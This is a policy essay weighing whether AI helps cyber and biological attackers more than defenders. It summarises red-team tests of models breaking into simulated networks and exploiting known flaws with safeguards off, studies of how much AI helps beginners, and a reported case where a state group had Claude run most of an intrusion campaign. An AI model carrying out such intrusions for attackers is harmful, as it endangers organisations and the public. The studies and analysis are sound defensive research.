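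Zero Energy had much better defences than the earlier networks, which were weakly defended, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The network took five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Many criminals could afford a typical successful run. The median one cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

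The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping attackers, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network ran automatic protection software but had no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was also a single, small network with no real users, so we can infer little about how the model would do elsewhere, even from 12 successes out of 12.

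But some of the limits may have made the AI look less capable than it is. AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. Peter Haigh, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

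AISI also measures hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Lyptus Research tested models on different tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The exact rate is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

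### From a known flaw to a working attack

A software flaw is dangerous only when somebody can turn it into an exploit, a working attack that uses it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI could do this. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley led the project, with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test used 898 known flaws in real software, including a Google browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, a model received a description and an input that triggered the flaw, and had two hours to produce an exploit.

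With standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, while most of the other models managed 15 or fewer. When the researchers repeated the successful attempts with those protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 45 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 21. The protections, which engineers had developed over decades mostly with human attackers in mind, therefore stopped between 70 and 85 percent of the two models' exploits.

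This result is encouraging, but 45 working exploits are still a lot, and the test probably understates what an attacker could do. Each model had only one attempt per flaw. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new cases well after the two-hour mark. The models also often got in through a different flaw from the one they had been given (69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5), which the researchers didn't count as a success, although a real attacker would.

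Defenders can use the same skill to decide which of a thousand reported flaws to fix first. AISI ran several frontier models against a copy of its own cloud systems, and each found at least one flaw worth patching.

Another set of tests used current products with no planted flaws. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran them with OpenAI and described them in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, part of a common browser and an up-to-date phone. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed several of the flaws that Astra found. If each generation of models keeps finding serious flaws that the last one missed, defenders are probably still some way from the point where Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve turns in their favour. However, neither model solved any challenge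 in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### How much AI helps a beginner

A model that can attack a network by itself might still be hard for an unskilled criminal to use. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to study this, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three series of hacking challenges. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

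AI made surprisingly little difference. Almost nobody completed the two harder series, with or without it. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the early questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than finish. The models' refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer.

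A follow-up a few months later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), got a very different result. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer as well as give advice. Using models available to the public in April 2026, Claude Code solved all the challenges, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. They gave it no expert guidance and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

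The two studies are compatible because participants in the first had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out themselves, while the agent in the second did the work. The first study is good evidence about chatbots in 2025, but it doesn't show that AI barely helps novices now. Sperisen and colleagues point out that their own test is also limited because the targets did not respond to attacks. It measured what attackers gained from AI, but not what defenders might gain.

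### Attacks outside the laboratory

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of malicious use in November 2025. It said a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

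More cases followed in 2026, starting with the January intrusion at the Monterrey water utility. In May, Google's researchers described what they believed was the first case of criminals planning a mass attack with an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to PYMNTS's *The End of the Artisanal Hack*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. In December, The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

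These reports leave little doubt that serious attackers use AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how much damage AI has added. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a translated email to a nearly automatic break-in, and it is usually unclear from the accounts whether the attack would have failed without AI. Some of the sources also have a commercial interest. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a large US government business, urges the government in its report to move faster on both attack and defence. The known cases are probably an undercount, though, because AI companies can detect misuse only on their own services, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with those companies.

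### The race to install a fix

Once a fix is public, the race is between the attacker's work on an exploit and the user's installation of the fix. If both times run from the day the fix comes out, the length of a user's exposure is:

time until the fix is installed − time until an exploit works

If the answer is negative, the user was safe from that flaw.

AI has probably shortened the time it takes to turn a flaw into an exploit. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 in which skilled people needed about three weeks on average. In tests by Wang and colleagues, successful attempts by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 took less than an hour on average. The comparison is rough, because the models succeeded with only a minority of the flaws and already had an input that triggered each one. Still, the race between attackers and defenders could change a lot for the flaws that AI can exploit.

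A well-staffed firm might install the fix in 12 hours. This would meet the NCSC's latest advice, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. A rural water utility might need two weeks, and even that is a generous assumption, since only about a third of British businesses even had a policy of installing security updates within that time.

| When an exploit works | The firm's exposure | The utility's exposure |
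|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks after the fix comes out | None | None |
| 1 hour after the fix comes out | 11 hours | Almost 14 days |
| 10 days before the fix comes out | 10.5 days | 24 days |

The utility takes 28 times as long to update as the firm, yet it is just as safe against the slower exploit. The faster exploit leaves it exposed for almost two weeks, even though it updates as quickly as before.

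Exposure doesn't always lead to a break-in. Suppose an exposed organisation has a 1 percent chance of being attacked on any given day, and ten such flaws come up each year at different times. Over the year, the firm has about a 5 percent chance of a break-in and the utility about a 75 percent chance. (The 1 percent is invented, and attackers may ignore a small utility for years. But as attempts get cheaper, the real figure should rise.)

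In the last row of the table, installing the fix quickly helps much less, because the attacker has found the flaw before the software's maker and both organisations are exposed until a fix exists. The defenders' best hope is for the maker to use AI to find such flaws first, or at least to write fixes sooner. Protections that don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw also help, as they did in the tests on the 898 flaws. A utility can get much of this benefit by keeping its pump controllers off the internet, without having to act faster than attackers.

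### Organisations at the trailing edge

Murphy and Stone think that debates about whether AI favours attackers or defenders overlook most companies. These debates usually assume that both sides will invest more as AI improves. A company like Google may well do this, and it has already used AI to find a flaw in a popular database program in time to fix it before the affected version came out. But the trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone describe invest little now, and many would struggle to use better tools even if they had them. In the British survey they cite, only 19 percent of businesses had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

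Some of Google's security work reaches small businesses that use its products. But many organisations also run old or custom-built software that no large company checks. AI can make it worthwhile for an attacker to search such software for flaws even if only a few organisations use it, while its maker may have no security staff or no longer exist.

Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, doubts that giving these organisations free AI tools would be enough. She argues that a food bank or a volunteer fire department has nobody to run the tools, and that hands-on help works better, citing a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a cybersecurity programme as utilities that worked alone.

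This is some of the most useful evidence on how to help a utility that wants to protect itself. But a utility that finishes a programme may still fail to stop an attack, and if the utilities chose whether to have a coach, the more motivated ones may have been more likely to accept.

Cleaveland wants more support for groups that already do this work, such as university clinics and state teams of volunteers. She also wants regional centres that could monitor many small organisations at once and get early access to AI models for defence. A centre that looked after 200 utilities could employ people who know how to install a fix without shutting off the water. Few of the utilities could afford to hire such people on their own.

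### What the forecasters expect

The National Academies report, published in June 2026, predicts that attackers will gain first. It argues that AI can reduce the steps and time needed for an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and writing convincing messages. A defender's work is harder to shorten because it involves checking alarms, coordinating several teams, and changing systems without breaking them. The gap between one hour and two weeks in the example above illustrates this difference.

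The paper suggests that defenders could come out ahead in the longer run, given investment and better incentives. AI could continuously search for flaws, install fixes and watch for intruders, which many organisations now do only from time to time. Defenders can also see their whole network, which attackers usually can't. Paul England, one of the paper's co-authors, says in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) that the main task is to shorten the time between the near-term period of higher risk and the later one that could favour defenders.

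*Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that the attackers' advantage could last because the best AI may become too expensive for defenders to use on everything they own, while attackers can use it on a single weak point. At the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for Zero Energy, testing 1,000 systems to the same depth would cost a defender $168,000 each time, which a bank could afford but a school district could not. But the price in AISI's test fell by about 60 percent from one Astra model to the next, so cost may turn out to be less of a problem than finding people to act on the results.

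Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. He argues that cyberattacks depend on creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defence depends on recognising patterns, which they do very well. The December tests are evidence against part of this argument. AISI watched the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which looks fairly creative. But solving a technical problem is different from deceiving a person who is looking for you, and no one at Zero Energy was looking for the attacker. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, though it was far ahead on most other tasks. Maschmeyer may therefore have underestimated how inventive AI can be but still be right that a watchful defender can catch it.

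Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the difficulty of breaking in limits most cybercrime. In their September 2026 essay on AI as Normal Technology, they argue that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods and that turning a break-in into money is harder. Suppose a gang can break into 20 companies a month but has only enough negotiators and money launderers to collect from five. If an AI model let the gang break into 200, it would still collect from only five.

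This is a good reason not to expect losses to rise as quickly as the models' test scores. But the gang could now choose the five richest victims out of 200, and AI might do some of the negotiating. The argument also barely applies to attackers who aren't trying to make money. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) thinks that a shortage of expert hackers has been the main reason states have rarely caused broad, lasting damage through cyberattacks, and that AI will ease that shortage. If he is right, and so are Narayanan and Kapoor, AI would add less to ordinary crime than to sabotage by hostile states.

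The National Academies' near-term forecast looks the most convincing for organisations that lag in security, because exploits are becoming faster and cheaper to develop and there is little sign that small utilities are installing fixes any sooner. The question is much more open for organisations with good security teams, because nobody has yet published a test like Zero Energy with a capable team defending the network.

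### Observations that would decide between them

AISI says it is adding active defences to its simulated networks. If security teams with comparable AI catch most intrusions before they do damage, that would support Maschmeyer's argument. If the attacking models still get through, his argument would be much weaker, and even well-staffed firms would have reason to worry.

Another useful test would be to run each new model on the same well-tested programs and count the serious flaws it finds that earlier models missed. A falling count would suggest that defenders are approaching the point where Garfinkel and Dafoe expect them to benefit. If the count stayed high, or programmers kept adding flaws as fast as the models found them, the long-term advantage that the National Academies hope for would be further away.

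Neither test would show what happens at a rural utility. That would require measuring how long small organisations take to install fixes for important flaws and how soon exploits for those flaws appear. The National Academies' optimism would look justified if these organisations began installing fixes before the exploits appeared. A government could collect these figures from the utilities it already inspects and use them to learn whether coaching works.

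Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that collecting the money is the bottleneck would require figures on both break-ins and criminals' total income. If break-ins rose steeply while income stayed about the same, that would suggest the claim is right. If both rose together, AI would probably be helping criminals collect money as well as break in. Sabotage would have to be counted separately, since income doesn't measure it.

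## Whether society can learn from a first attack: the case of biology

Biology is the hardest case for the view that societies build their own defences, because the release of a dangerous pathogen might leave society far less chance to learn. A rural utility, by contrast, can usually restore its systems after a break-in, and other utilities can learn from its mistakes.

Internal defences have mostly grown where attacks were frequent, survivable and visible, and where the people who could act bore the losses. Biological attacks are so rare that most hospitals will never face one, and their staff get almost no practice. Doctors might at first mistake an attack for a natural outbreak. A company that sold synthetic DNA to a terrorist would bear only a tiny part of the harm. A disease that spreads from person to person could kill millions before anyone worked out how to stop it.

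Bodies also take much longer to protect than computers. An administrator can install a software fix in an hour, but scientists have to design and test a new vaccine, factories have to make it, and nurses have to give it to billions of people one at a time. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an analysis in which a RAND team concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders do have more money, better equipment and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. But these advantages could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get.

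Natural outbreaks provide some practice for a biological attack, because masks, hospital beds and vaccines work the same way whether or not somebody released the disease on purpose. The practice is incomplete because an attacker could study a country's defences and release a disease in several airports on the same day.

### What it costs to leave a gap

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic biological attack every year until good defences are in place. The chance of at least one attack in *n* years is:

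1 − 0.98ⁿ

A 2 percent annual probability compounds to 9.6 percent over five years and 18.3 percent over ten. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has good evidence for the real figure.

Closing the gap in five years instead of ten would therefore lower the chance of a catastrophe by 8.7 percentage points. If an attack would kill a million people, this reduction would save about 87,000 lives on average. The table shows the effect of also halving the yearly risk.

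| Yearly chance of an attack | Gap of five years | Gap of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9.6 percent | 18.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 4.9 percent | 9.6 percent |

Halving the yearly risk for ten years would reduce the total chance by almost exactly as much as halving the length of the gap. Limits on access to AI might lower the yearly risk, while faster work on defences would shorten the gap. Halving both would cut the total chance by nearly three-quarters.

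The annual risk will probably rise if AI keeps improving. If it started at 1 percent and doubled each year, the chance of an attack within five years would be 28 percent. Finishing the defences one year early would reduce that to 14 percent, because about half of the risk would come from the fifth year.

Waiting for proof of the danger before spending money also lengthens the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests that policymakers ask whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time for them to change course. It may not arrive in time for a threat whose clearest evidence would be a successful attack.

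### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

The yearly risk depends partly on whether AI lets people do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks. The tasks modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

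The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had arranged for the models to run without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

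Some of the other results were better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

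So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. They hadn't planned to do this in advance. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 85 percent.

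The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups on such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

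Every model in the trial was also more than a year old by late 2026. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only partway through.

### Why developers are more worried than the trial suggests

AI companies publish a system card with most major new models, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, developers' reports on their models now describe a major terrorist attack with AI help, whether biological, chemical or digital, as a credible concern.

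Developers and the trial's researchers measured different things, so this doesn't contradict the trial. Many standard biology tests consist of written questions, often composed by experts in technical language. A model can answer such a question perfectly and still be of little use to a beginner who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one or doesn't know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues think strong scores on knowledge tests may exaggerate how much a model helps in a real laboratory.

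A developer deciding on safeguards wants to know the most harm a determined user could do with the model, but the trial measured how much the model helped an average beginner. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They point out that biology-specific models have become more accurate since the trial, and that future users may have better interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work.

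The results of planning studies have changed in the same direction. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two papers. In a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, AI gave no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack. A RAND paper from December 2025 concluded that current models could successfully guide users through technical processes involved in weapons development. Models had improved between the two, but the studies also used different methods and measured different outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the models.

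In cybersecurity, a similar finding about beginners went out of date within months because an AI agent could carry out the attack without a skilled person. Biology will probably change more slowly, since a language model can't do physical laboratory work. The size of the delay depends on how soon laboratories become automated and who can use the automated ones.

### Materials and skill as obstacles

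Sceptics argue that a lack of knowledge was never the main thing stopping terrorists. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make something that works and release it, and could fail at any of these stages. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial didn't even face all of these problems, because the researchers provided the laboratory and the supplies.

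History gives the sceptics some support. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed before the sarin attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts how fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States into the Iraq war, although terrorists after 9/11 made only crude weapons of low lethality. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the expected effect of AI on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

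A complicated plot also gives the police more chances to discover it. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) makes this argument and adds that AI will help security services notice suspicious purchases and travel.

The main reply is that none of the people in this history had AI. The same article that describes the earlier hype argues that terrorists, who are often well educated, will now likely be able to create pathogens that were out of reach for earlier militants. In the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, similarly argues that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly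 stronger results.

There is also evidence that terrorists use AI to make up for missing skills. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI models to operate captured weapons, improve its bombs and learn from failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." These were conventional weapons, and according to the article, none of the cases reached the scale that AI safety experts fear. But the cases weaken the argument that terrorists will ignore AI because they prefer simple methods.

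The sceptics are probably right about a beginner with a chatbot and no laboratory. Their argument is weaker for a trained biologist with a grudge, who already has much of the practical skill and might need help with only a few difficult steps. Nobody has published a trial with trained biologists on the scale of the one in Boston. If materials are the main obstacle, that is a strong reason to make dangerous ones harder to buy.

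### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains, a company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer looks suspicious. It then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

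Many leading companies have screened voluntarily for well over a decade, but others don't. A company that screens has to pay for it and sometimes turns away a sale, while the whole world shares the benefit. This is a weakest-link problem, because even if 95 out of 100 suppliers screened perfectly, a terrorist who found one of the other five would be no worse off than if none of them did. The market has no obvious way to get the last few suppliers to screen.

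American rules on DNA screening were incomplete in late 2026. The Trump administration scrapped an earlier federal framework in 2025 and promised a stronger replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that covers federally funded science and leaves rules for everyone else to Congress. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had a bill requiring federal agencies to act on screening, and members of the House had a narrower one. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening.

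A federal standard was also due to change what companies have to look for. From 13 October 2026, they would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list (Ram, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 2 October 2026). This matters because AI may design sequences with no close natural relative. Scientists showed in 2026 that AI models could design entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). But predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than comparing it with a list, and the government had not yet issued its promised guidance.

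A willing company could probably start basic screening within months, because the software already exists. Covering every supplier could take years, because it requires laws in many countries. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that many foreign companies would screen without a treaty if they had to do so to sell to American customers. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and notes that the industry supports making screening a legal requirement. This makes sense, because a company that already screens would like its competitors to bear the same cost.

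### Noticing an outbreak early

Screening can fail, so society also needs to notice quickly if someone releases a pathogen. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage or samples from air travellers for genetic traces of pathogens.

Discovering an outbreak a few days earlier can make a big difference. If infections double every four days, an outbreak discovered 12 days earlier is only an eighth as large when health officials start to respond. They might still be able to trace everyone's contacts when 100 people are infected, but it may be too late at 800.

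The United States began a national sewage-testing programme in September 2020, and by early 2022 more than 400 sites were taking part. That suggests a country can build a basic network in a year or two, at least during an emergency, when people are willing to pay for it. A system that can spot a completely new pathogen takes longer to build, because its operators have to read all the genetic material in a sample and work out what doesn't belong, rather than test for a disease they already know.

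Markets alone would not provide much early detection of outbreaks. A city that detects an outbreak first protects every other city, but it can't charge them for that protection. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense therefore calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics. AI could help by spotting an unusual pattern among thousands of ordinary infections. Private companies can build the tests and the software, but governments will probably have to be the main customers.

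### Masks and clean air

Good masks and air filters can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it, so they are especially useful against an attacker who has chosen a pathogen that existing vaccines don't protect against.

Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. Starting with one case, the tenth round of infection would produce about 9,500 new cases. If masks and filters halved the number that each person infects, the tenth round would produce only about nine. The outbreak would still be growing, but slowly enough that hospitals could cope and contact tracing might work.

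A government could probably build a large stockpile of reusable masks within a year or two if it ordered them before an emergency. Ordering them once an emergency has begun is much harder, as the shortages of early 2020 showed. Markets meet everyday demand for masks well, but a manufacturer earns nothing from a factory kept idle in case of a pandemic. Hospitals also have little reason to pay for stocks that may expire before anyone needs them. A government can solve this by buying the masks itself or by paying factories to keep spare capacity.

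Cleaning indoor air takes longer. A school can plug in a portable filter the day it arrives, but changing the ventilation in most offices, schools and trains could easily take a decade or more, because owners tend to replace these systems only when they renovate. The market supplies some clean air, since employers may pay for it to keep their staff from catching colds. But clean air is partly a public good, so the rest would probably require building codes or subsidies.

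### Faster vaccines

Vaccines can end a pandemic, but the first ones arrive late. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast by historical standards, yet much of the world waited another year or longer for doses.

Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting it would take years of preparation, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and maintaining factories that can switch products quickly. AI may help with design and testing, and the Cipher Brief article argues that a future pandemic might be shorter as a result. But AI can't do much to shorten the time it takes to see whether a vaccine is safe in people, or to deliver it to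 remote villages.

A company can't expect to sell a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet. During Covid, governments reduced the financial risk to companies by promising to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A market can supply vaccines quickly once governments or others have made such promises.

Even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days, people would depend on detection, masks and clean air for more than three months. These defences therefore work best together, and RAND recommends combining them. Guerra's team recommends safeguards on information, screening of materials, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response that can also identify the attacker. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND calls AI-enabled bioweapons a "potentially catastrophic yet manageable risk", provided that governments, scientists, health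 services and technology companies develop the safeguards.

Strong defences might also discourage an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Belfer Center report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, bases a national strategy on this idea. A hostile state might not release a disease if it expected the outbreak to end quickly. Strong defences would be less likely to deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care how likely the attack is to succeed.

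### What a first attack would teach

The Belfer Center paper on AI-enabled terrorism ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind might happen. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A society could survive many attacks of that size, which would give it a chance to learn from the first. Investigators could find out which model the attackers had used and how they had obtained their materials, and governments could close the gaps. Casper hopes the paper will help prevent a first attack or, failing that, make it easier to prevent a second and third.

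Casper expects the model behind a very large attack to be either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which its developer runs on its own servers, or an open-weight one. If the model is open-weight, investigators may learn less than they would like, because the developer may have no record of the misuse. He thinks there could be a credible risk of a major attack within months or a year or two, if there isn't one already. But he is less certain about biology than about hacking, partly because there is less open research and there have been no major incidents.

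The first major attack could therefore easily be a cyberattack, from which hospitals would learn to protect their computers but learn little about pandemics. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. A country that had just suffered a small chemical attack might spend heavily on detecting that chemical and neglect its vaccine factories.

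Carpenter and colleagues suggest having one group invent and refine catastrophic scenarios while insurance specialists estimate the likelihood of each and the damage it would do. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but a government could use them to see that it was spending almost nothing on a scenario that would cost it trillions.

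Because attacks are rare, society needs other ways to gain experience, and rehearsals can provide some of it. Inspectors could place test orders with DNA suppliers to see which ones refuse them, much as a friendly team tests a hospital's network. Health agencies could practise responding to an invented outbreak and time how long they take to notice it, distribute masks and start making a vaccine. A government that repeated these exercises every year would know whether the gap was getting shorter without waiting for an attack.

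## How long limits on access to AI can last

If a health agency learns from a rehearsal that it hands out masks too slowly, it needs time to improve. Limits on access to AI can give it some of that time, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer. The buffer's length depends on how quickly a dangerous capability becomes cheaper and how well companies and governments can keep it from people they don't trust. Events in 2026 provided some evidence on both.

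### Why controls wear out

Controls can weaken even if nobody relaxes them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, explains why with an economic model. In the model, people and organisations want an AI capability if it is worth more to them than it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more of them want it, but the number a government will tolerate having it may stay the same. The government then has to stop more of them every year, and its controls fail once this takes more effort than it can sustain.

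Suppose a capability costs $10 million at first and the price halves every year. Ten organisations think it is worth at least $10 million, and the number of interested organisations doubles each time the price halves. The government tolerates ten users. It spends $1 million a year on watching and stopping each additional organisation, and its budget for this is $100 million a year. (All of these numbers are invented.)

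| Year | Price of the capability | Organisations that want it | Number beyond the ten | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | $5 million | 20 | 10 | $10 million |
| 2 | $2.5 million | 40 | 30 | $30 million |
| 3 | $1.25 million | 80 | 70 | $70 million |
| 4 | $625,000 | 160 | 150 | $150 million |

The controls fail in year 4, although the government has neither changed its policy nor cut its budget.

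Export controls or rules for cloud companies could make the capability more expensive. If they made each year's price twice what it would otherwise be, the price in year 4 would be the one originally projected for year 3, and the controls would fail in year 5 instead of year 4. Doubling the enforcement budget would also gain one year.

A price increase deters only the buyers who value the capability at less than the new price. In year 3, doubling the price from $1.25 million to $2.5 million would deter the 40 organisations that value the capability at between those two amounts, but not a hostile state that values it at $50 million.

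Limits on access can last much longer if the cost of enforcement grows slowly as the number of people or organisations to monitor rises. Suppose the government could monitor the first ten extra organisations for $10 million, and each doubling of their number added only another $10 million, perhaps because a few cloud companies did most of the checking. The same budget would then last through year 9. Sytsma recommends investing in this kind of enforcement.

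Sytsma finds that the controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable. The report still predicts that export controls and similar tools will contain a capability only for a limited time, and it recommends that governments use that time to build defences.

A government can't use a model like this to work out how many years it has, because nobody knows how many people want a given capability or how much they would pay. The steady fall in price is also a simplification. If a developer published an equally capable open-weight model in year 2, the price might suddenly drop to $10,000, and in the example 10,000 organisations would then be interested. Watching them would cost almost $10 billion at the original rate. Even the cheaper kind of enforcement would cost about $110 million, which is more than the budget.

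### How fast others catch up

Costs fall because hardware improves, developers find more efficient methods, and knowledge spreads. These effects multiply, so if the same money bought 1.5 times as much computing power each year, and better methods halved the computing power a task required each year, the cost of the task would fall by two-thirds each year.

The cost of using a model can fall as quickly as the cost of building one, as happened with the cost of a successful attack on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

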